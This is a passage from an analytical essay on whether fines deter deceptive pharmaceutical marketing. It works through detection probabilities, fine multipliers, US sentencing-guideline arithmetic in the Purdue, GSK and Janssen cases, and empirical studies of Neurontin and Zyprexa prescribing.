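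Other facts suggest a lower figure. Of the employees in the 2009 study whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed, so even a large reward may not persuade everyone who knows of a deception to report it. A discovery also has to lead to a penalty. If only half of the exposed campaigns ended in one, the 49 per cent would fall to about 24 per cent. For a large deceptive campaign, a detection probability between a quarter and a half seems reasonable, but it is only a guess.

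| Detection probability | Fine needed for a $1 billion gain, paid at once | Paid after 3.8 years, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 33% (one in three) | $3.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 24% | $4.2 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 10% | $10.0 billion | $14.4 billion |

A court that doesn't know how likely a violation is to be punished should assume a low probability, unless it often punishes the innocent. Suppose a violation earns $1 billion, and the court assumes a one-in-three chance of punishment and sets a fine of just over $3 billion. If the real chance is one in four, the expected penalty is about $750 million, and the violation is still profitable. If the real chance is one in two, the expected penalty is about $1.5 billion, which is more than necessary, but the excess does no harm as long as companies that obey the law never have to pay it.

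A fine based on the average chance of paying can also fail to deter companies that hide their conduct well. If half of all companies face a 50 per cent chance of paying and half face a 10 per cent chance, the average is 30 per cent, and the fine that matches a $1 billion gain is $3.3 billion. That fine deters the companies more likely to be caught, but the others have an expected penalty of only $330 million. Companies act on their own estimate of the chances, so managers who think they are cleverer than the last offender will discount the fine even more.

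### Does the fine always need a multiplier?

In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), the law professor Richard Craswell accepts that multiplying the harm by 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the probability of detection, can work, but argues that it is not usually necessary. He points out that the standard argument treats *p* as fixed, but in practice companies that behave better are less likely to be punished, which itself rewards better behavior.

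In the argument's example, a factory has a 1 per cent risk of leaking toxic waste. A precaution would reduce the damage a leak causes from $6 million to $5 million, so it is worth $10,000 to society (1 per cent of the $1 million reduction). Without the precaution, the factory has a 25 per cent chance of paying for a leak. The right multiplier depends on how much the precaution lowers that chance.

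| Chance of paying after the precaution | What the factory saves in expected damages with no multiplier | Multiplier that makes the saving $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no change) | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

The usual formula is right only in the top row. In the bottom row, the factory should pay less than the harm it causes, because otherwise it would spend too much on precautions. A court could get the right result by working out a separate multiplier for each defendant, but few legal systems do this. US antitrust law and the False Claims Act both triple damages for every defendant.

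This is a good argument about precautions, where companies can do too much as well as too little, but it matters less for a lie about a clinical trial. A company that reports the trial honestly brings its chance of punishment for deception close to zero, and its choice between lying and telling the truth still depends on whether the expected fine, *p* × *F*, exceeds the gain, *G*. There is also no socially useful amount of lying that a large fine might discourage. But Craswell is right that a harm-based fine often needs no multiplier. If the Tarvenol deception did $5 billion of harm and earned $1 billion, a fine equal to the harm would give an expected penalty of $1.67 billion at one-in-three odds, which already exceeds the gain.

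Setting every fine at the same multiple of the gain may also lead companies to deceive on a smaller scale, where detection is less likely. A national campaign involves thousands of representatives, any of whom might sue, but a handful of people can run a small one. Suppose a national campaign earns $1 billion and has a one-in-three chance of detection, while a regional one earns $100 million and has a one-in-twenty chance. A fine of just over three times the gain would deter the national campaign. For the regional campaign, the same multiple gives an expected penalty of about $15 million, far less than the gain.

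The size of the fine can also change the detection probability. Hylton and Miceli (2005), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, describe this problem in lawsuits by injured people. If one victim in ten sues, the usual formula multiplies damages by ten. But awards of that size might persuade all ten victims to sue, and the defendant would then pay ten times the harm. Using data on American injury claims, they estimate that the right multiplier is roughly two. They call the figure preliminary, and it comes from ordinary accidents, where the victim usually knows who caused the injury.

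Larger penalties can also encourage whistleblowers to come forward, because their reward is a share of the recovery. If this raised the chance of detection from one in three to one in two, the penalty needed to deter a company that gains $1 billion would fall from $3 billion to $2 billion. Larger fines could therefore reduce the need for further increases, but only up to a point, because employees who already stand to receive tens of millions of dollars may not come forward much more readily for twice as much.

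### When the company cannot pay

A fine deters only up to the amount a company can pay. Coffee (1981) called this limit the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn*. In Coffee's example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is 8 per cent, the fine has to be $12.5 million to deter the crime. Because the company cannot pay that much, a $12.5 million fine deters it no more than a $10 million fine would.

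If *W* is the most the company can pay, the formula *F* > *G* ÷ *p* shows when fines can work at all:

*p* > *G* ÷ *W*

If a company expects to gain $1 billion from deceptive marketing and can pay up to $20 billion, a fine can deter it as long as its chance of having to pay is above 5 per cent. If it can pay only $2 billion, that chance has to be above 50 per cent. A 3.8-year delay before payment, discounted at 10 per cent a year, raises the 50 per cent threshold to 72 per cent.

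Coffee thought the fine needed to deter many corporate crimes would be more than the company could pay, because such crimes are easy to hide and very profitable. One example was a drug maker that saves its whole market by suppressing evidence of a new side effect. Coffee expected cases with gains of $10 million or more and detection probabilities below 10 per cent, which would require fines above $100 million, and doubted that many companies could pay that much.

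Large drug companies today can pay far more than that. GSK earned nearly $9 billion in 2011, so even the $4.3 billion fine in the Tarvenol example would have taken only about half of one year's profit. For a company of that size, the trap does not justify setting a gain-based fine too low. Harm-based fines, however, can be too large for even such a company to pay. The middle estimate of the harm from the Vioxx deception equals about twenty years of profit at GSK's 2011 rate, and dividing it by a one-in-three probability of detection would bring the fine to nearly sixty years of profit. The trap also applies to companies that depend on a single drug and to those whose owners have already taken the profits out.

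Instalments can help, and Becker favoured them because they let more offenders pay in money instead of going to prison. Coffee was more doubtful because a court would have to charge high interest and banks would hesitate to lend to a newly convicted company that might soon face lawsuits. Coffee also discussed an "equity fine", paid in the company's shares instead of cash. The simplest way out of the trap is to raise the probability of detection. Doubling it halves the necessary fine, and so halves the amount the company needs to have.

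Severe penalties can also hurt relatively blameless people. Coffee warned that the company passes the penalties on to them, and that judges hesitate to impose such penalties for this reason. Even a fine that is large enough under the formula will not deter if judges will not impose it.

### The people who decide

Managers decide whether a company breaks the law, but shareholders pay the fine, a distinction the analysis so far has ignored. Dyck and colleagues observe that managers who own little of a company may break the law to enrich themselves even when doing so costs the company more than it brings in.

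Suppose a sales director at Tarvenol's maker will earn a $2 million bonus if the deception succeeds, and the fine is high enough that the company can expect to lose $500 million overall. If the director owns 0.1 per cent of the shares, their part of that loss is $500,000, and they come out $1.5 million ahead. The company's expected loss would have to reach $2 billion to cancel the bonus through the share price alone.

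Delay makes this worse, because a director who sells their shares and leaves before the investigation becomes public loses nothing. GSK's Paxil promotion ended in 2003, and the chief executive who expressed regret for it in 2012 had taken over in 2008. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out that extra damages against a company often fall on its shareholders and customers without increasing the punishment of the employees responsible.

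Fines on a company can influence its managers because shareholders choose the directors, who set managers' pay. Shareholders who expect a large fine have reason to end sales bonuses that reward deception, hold back part of executives' pay for several years, or reclaim it after a violation. GSK made some of these changes, but a settlement required them, and the company later brought back sales targets. Shareholders can respond only if they know about the risk, and those who plan to sell within a year or two may not care.

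Coffee concludes that prosecutors should pursue both the company and the individuals. Much of the same evidence can be used against both, and each defendant has a reason to give evidence against the other in return for a lighter sentence. Fining the company still gives the owners a reason to supervise, but raising that fine is a very inefficient way to influence a manager who has a large bonus and few shares.

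### Fines that discourage companies from looking

In the 1990s, the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued that high fines can also make it cheaper for a company not to look for violations by its own staff. The company is often best placed to discover them, but by looking it creates evidence against itself.

Suppose regional managers at a drug company start ten deceptive campaigns without head office's approval. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered by the authorities and leading to a $100 million fine, so the company can expect to pay $200 million. A $10 million compliance department would deter four of the campaigns, but its reports would raise the chance of detection for the other six to 50 per cent. The company would then expect to pay $300 million in fines plus the $10 million, so it is $110 million better off without the department.

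Doubling the fine makes the company even less willing to set up the department. The company would now expect to pay $610 million with the department and $400 million without it, so the gap grows to $210 million. If the department stopped eight campaigns instead of four, only two would remain, and at the original fine the company would expect to pay $110 million in total, compared with $200 million without the department. High fines discourage monitoring only when monitoring raises the total fines the company can expect to pay.

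Arlen and Kraakman propose smaller fines for companies that monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate. If the fine for a self-reported campaign were $30 million, the original department would bring the total down to $100 million, and the company would gain by setting up the department. The discount is worth nothing unless the full fine stays high for companies that do not report.

How far this applies to the drug cases depends on who organised the deception. It fits a company whose regional managers break the rules to meet their targets, but it fits much less well where head office ran the campaign, because head office does not need a compliance department to tell it what it planned. Head office allegedly ran the campaign at GSK, where a product manager sent the misleading memo about Paxil to every representative who sold the drug. Companies may also set up compliance departments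 just to get the discount and make sure they find nothing.

### Fines that discourage useful speech

The argument for very large fines depends on innocent companies never having to pay them. Craswell explains that if a legal standard is clear and courts apply it without error, even an infinite penalty would in theory do no damage, since anyone can avoid it by complying. If courts make mistakes, every increase in the fine also discourages some lawful conduct.

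A fine large enough to deter deceptive marketing can also deter a company from sharing accurate and useful information. Suppose a company has an accurate report of a successful trial of an unapproved use. Telling doctors about it would help patients and earn the company $50 million, but there is a 2 per cent chance that a court would wrongly find the report misleading. With a $1 billion fine, the expected penalty is $20 million, so the company would still tell doctors. A $3 billion fine raises the expected penalty to $60 million, which is more than the company would earn, so it would withhold the report.

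No one knows how often this happens in drug marketing. The risk is probably greatest for off-label promotion, because the Justice Department, the courts and the companies still disagree about what the law forbids, and because doctors often have good reason to prescribe off-label. The risk is much smaller for a company that reports a failed trial as a success.

One response is to reserve the largest fines for companies that knew their claims were false, because a court is less likely to mistake an honest company for a deliberate liar than to misjudge a disputed reading of the evidence. Calandrillo (2012) objects to this approach in the law of punitive damages. On the economic view, an award above the harm should make up for the times the defendant escaped liability, whether or not the conduct was morally offensive, because even an accidental escape weakens deterrence.

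Calandrillo's logic is sound if courts can estimate *p*, each defendant's chance of being caught. They rarely can, but intent may be a useful substitute. Miceli and Stone (2010) note in *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* that one could argue that people who do wrong on purpose also try to avoid detection. Most of the whistleblower complaints about off-label marketing described efforts to conceal it, which fits this argument. The formula itself would then give a larger multiplier for deliberate deception, because *p* is lower.

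However, Coffee noted that proving intent can be exceedingly difficult when the defendant is an office worker accused of breaking a regulation. If the need to prove knowledge reduced the chance of a penalty from one in three to one in four, the fine for a $1 billion gain would have to rise from $3 billion to $4 billion.

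## How fines are calculated, and why less is collected

An American court calculates a company's fine by starting from the money involved in the offence and adjusting for how blameworthy the company was. It does not estimate the chance that the company would have escaped punishment. The fine can reach several billion dollars, but the amount the company pays depends on what assets it has left, whom else it owes and what its lawyers can negotiate.

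### The ceiling and the guidelines

Under a general federal statute, the maximum fine for a company that commits a felony is the greatest of $500,000, twice the gross gain anyone made from the offence, and twice the gross loss to its victims.

Below that ceiling, judges consult the federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory. For a company, the calculation has four steps.

1. **Base amount.** This is usually the company's gain or the loss it caused, whichever is larger. A table based on the seriousness of the offence supplies a minimum.
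2. **Culpability score.** Every company starts with 5 points. If senior managers took part or tolerance of the offence was pervasive, a company with at least 1,000 employees gets 4 more, and one with at least 5,000 gets 5. A recent similar offence adds 1 or 2 points and obstructing the investigation adds 3. An effective compliance programme can take off 3. Cooperating and admitting guilt takes off 2, or 5 if the company also reported itself promptly.
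3. **Multipliers.** For scores from 1 to 10, the lower multiplier is 0.2 times the score and the upper one is 0.4 times the score. A score of 5 gives a range of 1 to 2.
4. **Fine range.** The court multiplies the base amount by both multipliers.

If Tarvenol's maker gained $1 billion and had a culpability score of 8, its fine range would be $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. But if no victim's loss exceeded that gain, the statute would cap the fine at $2 billion. When the same gain or loss determines both the base amount and the cap, multipliers above 2 can't raise the fine any further.

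### Purdue's fine

Purdue agreed in October 2020 to plead guilty to three conspiracies, which ran at various times between 2007 and 2017. It admitted defrauding the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which limits how many opioids companies may make. Purdue had kept a list of prescribers its sales representatives should no longer visit because of signs of abuse, but it still included those prescribers' 1.4 million OxyContin prescriptions in the sales data it used to request larger quotas. It also admitted paying kickbacks to two prescribers and to Practice Fusion, the medical software company.

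The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020) sets out the calculation.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | $2 billion | Estimated loss from the offences |
| Starting score | 5 | The same for every company |
| Size and managers' role | +4 | At least 1,000 employees |
| Recent similar offence | +2 | Presumably the 2007 OxyContin case |
| Cooperation and guilty plea | −2 | No credit for reporting itself |
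| Culpability score | 9 | 5 + 4 + 2 − 2 |
| Multipliers | 1.8 to 3.6 | 0.2 × 9 and 0.4 × 9 |
| Fine range | $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion | Multipliers × $2 billion |

The two sides agreed on a fine of $3.544 billion, $56 million below the bottom of the range, and a $2 billion forfeiture, bringing the criminal total to $5.544 billion. Purdue accepted the resulting range but disputed the 4 points for its size and its managers' role. Without those points it would have scored 5, for a range of $2 billion to $4 billion, and the same fine would have been near the top.

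A fine in the upper half of the official range may never have been legally possible. If the $2 billion loss was also the largest figure that counted towards the ceiling, the fine could not have exceeded $4 billion. Prosecutors could have argued for a higher ceiling by showing that Purdue or its owners had gained more than $2 billion from the offences.

### What the government collected

Purdue had been in bankruptcy since 2019, and the amount a creditor collects in bankruptcy can depend more on its priority than on the size of the debt. Suppose a bankrupt company has $1 billion and owes $200 million to a creditor with priority and $8 billion to unsecured creditors, who have no collateral and no priority. The creditor with priority is paid in full, and the others share the remaining $800 million, or 10 cents for every dollar they are owed. If $3 billion of the unsecured debt is a criminal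 fine, the government collects $300 million. Doubling the fine to $6 billion would raise that to about $436 million, and the extra $136 million would come from the other unsecured creditors, who may include injured patients.

Purdue's fine was an unsecured claim of this kind. Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that most people suing the company had not named a sum, but the rest sought more than $40 trillion in total. The forfeiture had priority over every other debt, but the government agreed to give up most of the cash.

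| Part of the federal resolution | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $3.544 billion | Unsecured claim |
| Forfeiture | $2 billion | $225 million due in cash; credit of up to $1.775 billion |
| Civil settlement | $2.8 billion | Claim in the bankruptcy |
| Total | $8.344 billion | $225 million in cash |

The credit was for money and other value that Purdue's bankruptcy plan gave to state, local and tribal governments. It reduced the forfeiture, not the fine, and applied only if a company with a public mission replaced Purdue. Mulvihill writes that the federal government agreed to collect $225 million in all, 2.7 per cent of the $8.344 billion. Lawyers and other professionals in the bankruptcy had by then cost more than $1 billion.

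That 2.7 per cent measures what the federal government received, not what Purdue lost. The company gave up everything it had, and the federal government accepted less so that other creditors could receive more. But almost none of the $3.544 billion fine itself was paid.

The larger sum in the news, $7.4 billion, is the value of Purdue's separate bankruptcy settlement. *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Davis Polk, the firm that represented Purdue, says the plan took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sackler family, Purdue's former owners, will contribute $6.5 billion to $7 billion. Most of the settlement goes to governments for dealing with the opioid crisis, and up to $865 million goes to individual victims, who can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over Purdue's business. Adding the $5.5 billion sentence to the $7.4 billion settlement would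 count up to $1.775 billion twice and include a fine that the government is not collecting.

Much of Purdue's money had also gone to the Sacklers before the government could fine the company. The family received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, and said that nearly half went on taxes for the business. They will pay their contribution over 15 years, beginning with $1.5 billion. Purdue's lawyers told Judge Madeline Cox Arleo that the family needed time to sell other businesses, and she replied, "They'd rather pay it from future money than pay it now." If the total is $7 billion and the rest comes in equal yearly instalments, the contribution is worth about $5.3 billion today at 5 per cent interest.

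Arleo sentenced Purdue in Newark on 28 April 2026, after hours of testimony from people who had been addicted or had lost relatives. Many asked her to reject the deal. "The inadequacy of what the law can offer today must be plainly stated," she said, according to Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case*. Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026) reports that she accepted the deal as the best choice she had and added, "I wish there was more I was empowered to do."

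Under the federal rule that the parties used for the plea, Arleo had to accept the agreed sentence or reject the whole agreement. If she had rejected it, Purdue could have withdrawn its guilty plea, and the bankruptcy settlement would have faced more delay. Even if she could have imposed $7.2 billion, the only result would have been a larger unsecured claim. The agreement also ruled out restitution, on the ground that identifying and paying the victims would complicate the sentencing too much.

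### GSK's three fines

Prosecutors seem to have used the same method for GSK's fines in 2012. Each of the three fines that the U.S. Department of Justice announced is exactly 1.6 times a multiple of $1,000. The Paxil fine of $159,768,000, for example, is 1.6 times $99,855,000. The three fines divided by 1.6 add up to $598,009,000. This suggests that prosecutors applied a multiplier of 1.6 to about $598 million.

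This is an inference from the arithmetic, but two other facts support it. First, 1.6 and a few values of 0.8 or lower are the only minimum or maximum multipliers in the guidelines that turn all three fines into round thousands, and the lower values would imply an improbably small culpability score. Second, 1.6 is the minimum multiplier for a culpability score of 8. A company with more than 5,000 employees gets that score if its managers were involved and it then cooperates and pleads guilty (5 + 5 − 2).

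If the inference is right, the base amounts may be the closest thing to an official estimate of GSK's unlawful gain. Dividing the base amount for each drug by the total GSK paid the government over that drug gives the probability of having to pay at which the company would have broken even.

| Drug | Inferred base amount | Fine plus civil payment | Payment ÷ base | Break-even chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
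| Paxil | $99.9 million | $212 million | 2.1 | 47% |
| Wellbutrin | $346.5 million | $721 million | 2.1 | 48% |
| Avandia | $151.6 million | $900 million | 5.9 | 17% |

On these figures, the payments over Paxil and Wellbutrin would have deterred GSK only if it thought it had almost an even chance of having to pay, which is at the top of the plausible range of a quarter to a half. Interest at 5 per cent a year over the delay of eleven and a half years in the Paxil case raises the required chance from 47 to about 82 per cent. Before interest, the Avandia payment seems large enough to deter even if the chance of having to pay was only one in five.

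The base amounts could also be estimates of loss, or simply numbers the two sides agreed on. The table leaves out whatever GSK paid to patients who sued. Still, the Paxil figure is believable, at about a third of the $300 million estimated earlier for sales to minors with mood disorders.

### A multiplier for blame

The multiplier in the guidelines depends on how blameworthy the offender is, while the economists' multiplier makes up for violations that go unpunished, so one can be high when the other is low.

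| Fact about the company | Sentencing multiplier | Economists' multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of employees, with managers involved | Higher | Lower, if more people could report the offence |
| Recent similar offence | Higher | Lower, if regulators are watching the company |
| Obstruction of the investigation | Higher | Higher, because hidden offences are harder to detect |
| The company reported itself | Lower | Lower, because detection is then certain |

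Suppose two companies each gain $1 billion from deception. One runs a national campaign with an even chance of leading to a penalty, and the other runs a small, well-hidden scheme with a one-in-ten chance. Under the economic formula, the fine would be $2 billion for the national campaign and $10 billion for the hidden scheme. Under the guidelines, the national campaign would probably get the higher score, because more managers took part and the company is likely to be larger.

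The ceiling of twice the gain or loss limits deterrence more than the score does. A fine of twice the gain deters only if the company has at least an even chance of paying it. Other payments can make up for lower odds. If a court imposed the highest fine and also ordered forfeiture of the whole gain, the company would pay three times the gain, just enough to deter at one-in-three odds. GSK forfeited far less, $43 million for Paxil and Wellbutrin, or about a tenth of the two drugs' inferred base amounts.

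A ceiling based on loss can allow a much larger fine than one based on gain, but prosecutors then have to prove the loss or persuade the company to agree to a figure.

### Triple damages and a penalty for every claim

The False Claims Act's formula uses only the government's loss and the number of false claims, with no culpability score and no ceiling of twice the gain. In the case that led to the record judgment against Janssen over its two HIV drugs, the jury found 159,574 false claims and a federal loss of $120,004,736, as trial judge Quraishi records in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products, LP* (2025). He then set a penalty of $8,000 per claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janssen Liability Increased to $1.6 Billion in Drug Fraud Suit* (2025).

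- Triple damages: 3 × $120,004,736 = $360,014,208
- Civil penalties: 159,574 × $8,000 = $1,276,592,000
- Total: $1,636,606,208

The penalties make up 78 per cent of the total, and the judge had little power to reduce them. Even at $5,000 per claim, the statutory minimum before inflation, they would have come to about $798 million. The number of claims also depends on billing habits unrelated to blame. At $8,000 per claim, a patient who collects pills monthly generates twelve claims and $96,000 in penalties a year, while one who collects the same pills every three months generates four claims and $32,000.

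Because each claim is so expensive, much of the dispute is about which claims Janssen caused. The jury had to decide whether the marketing was a "substantial factor" in the claims and whether the claims were a foreseeable result. The whistleblowers showed that Janssen had trained its representatives to promote the drugs off-label. Their damages expert testified that thousands of doctors who heard the off-label messages prescribed the drugs off-label at much higher rates than doctors Janssen had not contacted.

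Janssen objected that nobody had shown the effect on any named doctor or patient. Quraishi held that detailed circumstantial evidence was enough. That seems right, because requiring proof for each prescription would make large campaigns the hardest to punish. But the comparison between doctors has the same weakness as the studies of payments, since representatives usually visit the doctors most likely to prescribe. Janssen also told the jury that doctors with no connection to the company had written almost 200,000 off-label prescriptions. If a quarter of the 159,574 claims would have been made anyway, and their average value was the same as the rest, excluding them would cut the judgment by about $409 million.

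Janssen also argued that the marketing could not have mattered to the government, which had known about the allegations for more than a decade and was still paying for the drugs. But Janssen's own president had told the jury that the government would demand its money back if it discovered off-label marketing. Quraishi let the federal verdict stand but set aside a separate $30 million award to the states for lack of evidence, according to Fidelity's *Johnson & Johnson unit ordered to pay $1.64 billion*.

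### The appeal and the limits on fines

The Third Circuit heard Janssen's appeal on 18 March 2026. The judges seemed unsure about the evidence and the jury instructions but showed little eagerness to abolish whistleblower suits, according to Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP*. A week later the court sent the case to a mediator, and it had not ruled when Radick wrote *More Developments in the Constitutional Challenge to the False Claims Act* in June (Radick, 2026). A mediated settlement could reduce the payment without deciding the legal questions.

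Janssen argues that its penalties are "grossly excessive" under two constitutional rules. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court has taken to mean fines grossly disproportionate to the offence. Due process limits punitive damages, and the Court has said that awards of ten or more times the harm will rarely satisfy it. Janssen says the judge gave the wrong weight to how reprehensible its conduct was and to the gap between the punishment and the harm, according to NYU's *Third Circuit Has Opportunity to Rule on Constitutionality of False Claims Act*.

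The size of that gap depends on what counts as punishment. The civil penalties are 10.6 times the government's loss. The ratio rises to 12.6 if the two-thirds of the damages above the loss also count as punishment, and falls to 3.5 if all the triple damages count as compensation for loss, delay and the cost of the case. Janssen's argument is fairly strong at the first two ratios and weak at the third.

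A high ratio isn't necessarily excessive for deterrence. The whole judgment is 13.6 times the government's loss, which the economic formula would justify if such violations led to a penalty about 7 per cent of the time. If they did so a third of the time, the triple damages alone would have been enough. In the parts of the case that Quraishi discusses, nobody estimated this probability, and the constitutional tests do not require an estimate.

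A court may soon have to consider a $165 million penalty that CVS Health is challenging in a case where the jury found no damages (Bloomberg Government, *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments*, 2025). A strict limit on the ratio of penalty to loss would rule out any penalty for false claims that cost the government nothing. That would be hard to reconcile with a law meant to discourage false claims before they do damage.

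Companies that settle rarely raise these objections. In its plea agreement, for example, Purdue waived any claim that the forfeiture was an excessive fine. Courts therefore develop the limits on fines mainly in the few cases that go to trial.

The challenge to whistleblower suits is about who may sue. Two business groups supporting Janssen argued that Congress had given private people a "core executive power" by letting them seek penalties on behalf of the United States without the president's control. They noted that the Justice Department's legal office once considered the suits "patently unconstitutional". The government's lawyer replied that Congress, presidents and courts have accepted such suits since the country's founding. He also argued that whistleblowers are not government officers, because they hold no office that passes to a successor.

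The business groups on Janssen's side wanted the court to strike down the provision in every case, which requires showing that it could never be valid. Judge Cindy Chung asked why it would not be valid when the government takes over the suit. Four appeals courts have rejected the same challenge, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected a related one in September 2026. But the Eleventh Circuit's ruling may do little to stop new challenges, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests*.

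A victory for Janssen on this point would have effects well beyond its own case. The earlier rough estimate of how much whistleblower rewards increase detection implies that, without them, the fine needed to deter a given gain would be about 50% larger. A victory on excessive fines would make that larger fine harder to impose.

### Settlement and tax

Most companies settle, so they pay a negotiated amount. Suppose Tarvenol's maker would owe $3 billion if it lost at trial and has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payment at trial is $1.8 billion, plus $50 million in legal fees, so it should accept any settlement below $1.85 billion. The government would spend $20 million on a trial, so it should accept anything above $1.78 billion. If the law became less certain and the company's chance of winning rose to 70 per cent, the settlement would fall to about $900 million. The threat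 of exclusion pushes settlements up.

The settlement discount weakens deterrence unless the original penalty is set high enough to allow for it. If the chance of detection is one in three, a $3 billion penalty deters a $1 billion gain, but if cases settle for $1.8 billion, the expected penalty is only $600 million.

In a criminal case, the two sides can bargain over the numbers used to calculate the fine as well as the fine itself. At Purdue's score of 9, every $100 million taken off the base amount lowers the bottom of the fine range by $180 million. GSK's guilty plea was the same type as Purdue's, according to the *Glaxo settlement agreement*, so its judge also had to accept the agreed sentence or reject the deal. Such bargaining makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a base amount is an honest estimate or was chosen to produce a fine both sides could accept.

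Tax can reduce the cost further. American companies cannot deduct criminal fines from their taxable income, but they can often deduct payments that compensate the government for its losses. Since the law changed at the end of 2017, they have generally been able to deduct these payments only if the settlement identifies them as restitution or as the cost of coming into compliance, so companies now have a reason to bargain over the wording. The federal tax rate on company profits was 35 per cent when GSK settled in 2012. If GSK could deduct half of its $2 billion in civil payments, it saved $350 million, and the $3 billion settlement cost it $2.65 billion after tax.

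However, critics of the deduction often overlook that the company also paid tax on its profits from the violation. At today's rate of 21 per cent, a $1 billion unlawful gain leaves $790 million after tax. If the company has a one-in-three chance of paying a penalty, the penalty has to exceed about $2.4 billion to deter it, or $3 billion if the company can deduct it in full.

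## Whether past penalties changed behaviour

Judging by the figures so far, the penalties in many drug cases look too small to deter deceptive marketing. Companies may have changed their behaviour anyway, because managers also worry about bad publicity, exclusion and losing their jobs. Several groups of researchers have looked for signs of such a change in prescriptions, advertisements and the number of cases.

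### What would count as evidence

A penalty deters if companies deceive doctors less often than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so researchers have to compare a company's behaviour after the penalty either with its behaviour before or with behaviour at companies or in places that the penalty did not affect.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure changes in behaviour. The most direct measure is what sales representatives tell doctors, but outsiders rarely hear those conversations. Prescriptions are easier to count, but they also depend on doctors' habits, new research and rival drugs. The number of legal cases depends partly on how hard the authorities look for violations.

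Repeat offences alone don't show whether penalties changed behaviour, because a company can deceive less often and still be penalised again. Suppose 100 drug companies each run ten deceptive campaigns in a decade, and each campaign has a one-in-three chance of leading to a penalty. If larger fines then persuade every company to run only four in the next decade, the number of deceptive campaigns falls by 60 per cent, but about 41 of the companies would still pay at least two penalties in that decade.

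David Becker and colleagues found signs of deterrence in a study of hospitals. They looked at spending on Medicaid fraud investigators in all 50 states and found that stiffer enforcement led for-profit hospitals to make less use of the expensive billing codes involved in overcharging. This finding may not apply to drug marketing, because investigators can check the bills hospitals send to the government, but the government receives no record of what a sales representative tells a psychiatrist.

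### Neurontin

In *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use*, Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues (2011) could find only one earlier test of this kind, the hospital study. They examined Neurontin (gabapentin), which the FDA approved in 1993 as an additional treatment for adults with epilepsy. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, promoted it for depression, back pain, migraine and other conditions.

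A whistleblower sued Warner-Lambert in August 1996. The complaint was under seal, but the company learned of the investigation through subpoenas. A judge made the complaint public in January 2000. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty and paid $430 million. The researchers expected off-label use to grow more slowly once the company knew about the suit, and more slowly still once doctors and insurers knew.

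The researchers used claims from two state programmes, in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, that pay for medicines for older people on low incomes. Between 1994 and 2005, patients who had not taken the drug for at least 180 days filled 58,817 first prescriptions. The researchers inferred the reason for each prescription from the patient's diagnoses and other medicines. They counted anyone with a seizure disorder, or on another anticonvulsant, as an epilepsy patient, which, if anything, understated off-label use. They then fitted a trend line that could change direction at each of the three legal dates.

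The table shows the quarterly change in new users per 10,000 people enrolled. The last row combines the earlier trend with the reported change after the settlement.

| Period | Psychiatric disorders (off-label) | Nerve pain (mostly off-label) | Epilepsy (approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suit, to August 1996 | Minimal growth | Minimal growth | Minimal growth |
| Sealed investigation, to December 1999 | 10.6 faster than before | 9.7 faster than before | +3.4 |
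| Public investigation, to May 2004 | +8.7 | +9.6 | +0.9 |
| After the settlement, to December 2005 | −6.2 | −4.6 | −2.0 |

Off-label use kept growing for nearly eight years after the whistleblower sued, and making the accusations public did not significantly slow it. The company may have kept promoting the drug. Off-label sales were about $2 billion in 2004 alone, so the settlement equalled about eleven weeks of those sales.

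Or the company may have stopped the promotion while doctors kept prescribing the drug out of habit. Kesselheim and colleagues cite research in Florida which found that ending promotion did not affect the growth in prescriptions for bipolar disorder. Those prescriptions fell only when the insurer began to require approval in advance. Many studies of drug marketing contradict a third possibility, that promotion never influenced doctors much.

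The researchers consider the fall after the settlement "weak evidence" of deterrence, partly because use fell most steeply for psychiatric disorders, where the drug had least support. The evidence may be even weaker than they suggest. At the time of the settlement, roughly five times as many patients were starting Neurontin for psychiatric disorders or nerve pain as for epilepsy. The psychiatric trend then dropped by 14.9 and the epilepsy trend by 2.9, also a ratio of about five. Approved and unapproved uses therefore slowed by about the same proportion, which suggests that doctors were losing interest in the drug as a whole.

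Pfizer had reasons other than the settlement to promote Neurontin less. Regulators approved two rival treatments for nerve pain in late 2004, including Pfizer's own Lyrica. Generic versions of Neurontin also arrived around the time of the settlement, and a company has little reason to promote a drug once pharmacies can supply a rival's cheaper copy.

### Zyprexa, and a study of many settlements

Some of the same researchers therefore chose a case with a better comparison, the antipsychotic Zyprexa (olanzapine), for *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017). In January 2009 its maker, Eli Lilly, agreed to pay $1.4 billion over off-label promotion to the federal government and the states that had joined the federal case. Other states pursued Lilly separately and settled at different times, and six took no action.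 If the settlements changed prescribing, the change should have been largest in the states that took part.

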